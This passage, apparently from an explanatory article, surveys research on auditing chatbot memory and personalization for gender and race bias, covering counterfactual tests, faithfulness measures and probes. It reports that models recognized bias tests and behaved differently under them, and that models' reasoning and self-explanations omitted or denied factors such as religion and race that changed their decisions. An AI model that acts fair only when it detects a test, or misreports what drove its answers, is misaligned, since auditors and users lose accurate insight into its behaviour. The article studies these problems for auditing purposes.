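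Across random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when it wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with people's (0.86). Its ratings for race were less reliable, with correlations of 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The low rates are therefore better evidence about gender than about race. An early version of the test also produced many false alarms, because when GPT-4o knew which answer had gone to which group, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same label after the researchers swapped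 the groups, so they fixed the problem by hiding the groups from GPT-4o.

Gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the model got the user's name from memory as when it got the name from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. ChatGPT's prompt for custom instructions stated that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and told the model to acknowledge it only when it was directly related to the request. This may explain part of the difference, though the researchers didn't test it.

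Eloundou and colleagues tested only whether users' names changed answers that names shouldn't affect. They point out that a chatbot that never responds would have no name bias, so other measures are needed too. Swapping names also can't detect bias related to how people write or what they ask about.

### What later audits changed

Later audits have tested whether names are a good stand-in for a demographic group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice that shouldn't depend on race or gender. They signaled the user's group through a name, a dialect, past conversations or a direct statement in memory.

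In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave opposite results about which racial group got more favorable answers, and the difference was too large to be due to chance. An audit using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

Models often don't connect a name with a group. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99% of the time from a direct statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from typical names, depending on the list of names. An audit based on names may therefore underestimate how much an answer changes when a memory states the user's race. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* also found larger differences between groups with explicit statements than with implicit cues.

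Researchers have also begun to test whether their audits can detect an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, assess job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. To check the audit's sensitivity, they added artificial differences to the rankings. The audit measured a difference of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but it couldn't distinguish the smaller result from zero, so it could have missed small effects.

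Being first on a list helped a candidate by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic difference the study measured. The models also recognized the most obvious tests. When four candidates had identical applications and different names, the models always ranked them as ties, and when asked openly about the request's purpose, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. An auditor of memory can reduce this problem by never showing the model both versions at once. The study covers people a model evaluates, so it doesn't show how models treat their own users.

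It is less clear now than in 2024 whether training reduces such differences. Eloundou and colleagues found that gender stereotyping was roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before. But Demir and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made a small Qwen model's answers more helpful while increasing differences between groups. One cause was the reward model, which gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt described a White or male person.

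The models' starting points probably explain part of the disagreement. Demir and colleagues first trained their model on conversations that never mentioned people, so it had little bias to remove, and OpenAI's training may have included other steps to reduce stereotypes. The Meta researchers' best method, which compares the rewards for both groups' answers under the same prompt, slowed the growth of the differences but didn't prevent it. Another of their methods did well on multiple-choice fairness tests but much worse on written answers, so an audit should test the kind of answers users receive.

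### Changing one fact about a person

The idea behind these tests resembles *counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A system is counterfactually fair if its output for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. As Demir and colleagues restate it,

P(Ŷ_a = o | Z = z, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = o | Z = z, A = a).

Here A is the protected attribute, such as gender, and a is the person's actual value for it. Z is everything else the system observes about the person. Ŷ_a is the system's output if the attribute is a, and Ŷ_a′ is its output if the attribute had been a′. The equation requires every possible output o to be equally likely in both cases.

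Kusner and colleagues change the attribute in a causal model, so anything it influences can change with it. If Ruth were 30 instead of 67, she would also have had a shorter career. A counterfactual test of memory usually edits one entry and leaves the rest unchanged, which can create an implausible person, such as a 30-year-old with 40 years of nursing experience. The contradiction, rather than the age, may then change the model's answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate pairs of loan applications in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, and they acknowledge that some combinations were unlikely, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia who belonged to a Hindu community.

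The remaining facts can also reveal the one the auditor removed. If the auditor deletes the memory that Ruth is 67 but leaves one that mentions her 40 years as a nurse, the model may still infer that she is older and give the same advice about ibuprofen. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that her age had no effect. To check for this, the auditor can ask another model to guess her age from the rest of the profile. If the guess is close, the auditor should repeat the test with those clues removed too, although a change in the answer could then come from any of the removed facts.

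The right test depends on the purpose of the audit. A developer deciding whether an entry needs to be in the prompt should remove only that entry. To learn whether older users get worse answers, the developer needs to compare whole profiles that differ in the ways real people of different ages do.

### Asking the model which facts it used

Counterfactual tests require many answers, so it would be cheaper to ask the model what influenced it. An explanation is *faithful* if it mentions a fact when the fact changed the answer and leaves it out when it didn't. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure of this, the correlation between influence and mention across many cases. Suppose an auditor tests 100 facts and then asks the model which ones mattered:

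| | Model mentions it | Model doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact changed the answer | 12 | 8 |
| Fact didn't change the answer | 16 | 64 |

The correlation is

(12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 0.36.

A perfect explainer would score 1. A model can't get a high score by mentioning everything, because its mentions would then be unrelated to how much each fact influenced the answer. The same paper uses this idea to train models, rewarding an explanation for mentioning a factor only if that factor changed the decision.

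Researchers disagree about how much a model's explanations of its own answers reveal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether these explanations help another model predict what the first model will do in similar cases. They helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the other model's wrong predictions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more skeptical. It argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. It adds that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Both papers could be right, because an explanation can help predict a model's behavior without accurately describing its cause. For an audit of memory, the cases where the explanation is wrong matter most, as when models in Kantharuban and colleagues' experiment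 wrongly denied that race had influenced their recommendations.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

The reasoning that a model writes before answering can also omit facts that changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for factors that changed decisions on job, loan and university applications but that the models' reasoning rarely cited as a justification. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

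The researchers dropped many other factors because the models cited them, so written reasoning often contains useful evidence. But a fact the reasoning doesn't mention may still have affected the answer. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, similarly found that bias in five models' reasoning correlated at less than 0.6 with bias in their answers. Most of the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

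Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained linear probes that detected a stereotyped group the models almost never named when asked. However, a probe, like the attention weights that Hu and colleagues measured, is only indirect evidence, because a model can encode information that doesn't affect its answer. To establish an effect, a developer has to change the internal activity and check whether the answer changes, which is another kind of counterfactual test.

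A model's guess about the user can also fail to explain its behavior. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, the open model OLMo-2 never inferred from a request in African American English that the user was Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed that of the other two models. An auditor who looked only for an inferred race would have missed this effect.

### What users can check

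Users can't run probes, but they can check the sources that ChatGPT may list below an answer. When OpenAI introduced this list alongside GPT-5.5 Instant, VentureBeat warned that companies could have an incomplete second record that conflicts with their own logs. The list doesn't show how the answer would have differed without a given memory. If Ruth sees her age listed under the ibuprofen answer, she doesn't know whether it lowered the suggested dose or only changed the greeting.

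Ruth can run a rough counterfactual test herself. OpenAI offers an "Unpersonalized" option in ChatGPT's temporary chats, which leaves out memories and custom instructions. She could ask about rent control several times with that option and several times in new personalized temporary chats, which don't create memories that could affect later attempts. If the verdict consistently differs between the two, information ChatGPT has about her is probably affecting it. The comparison removes all her facts at once, so she can't tell which one is responsible. A developer could find out by repeating the test with each fact removed in turn, and then with combinations removed in case some facts duplicate each other.
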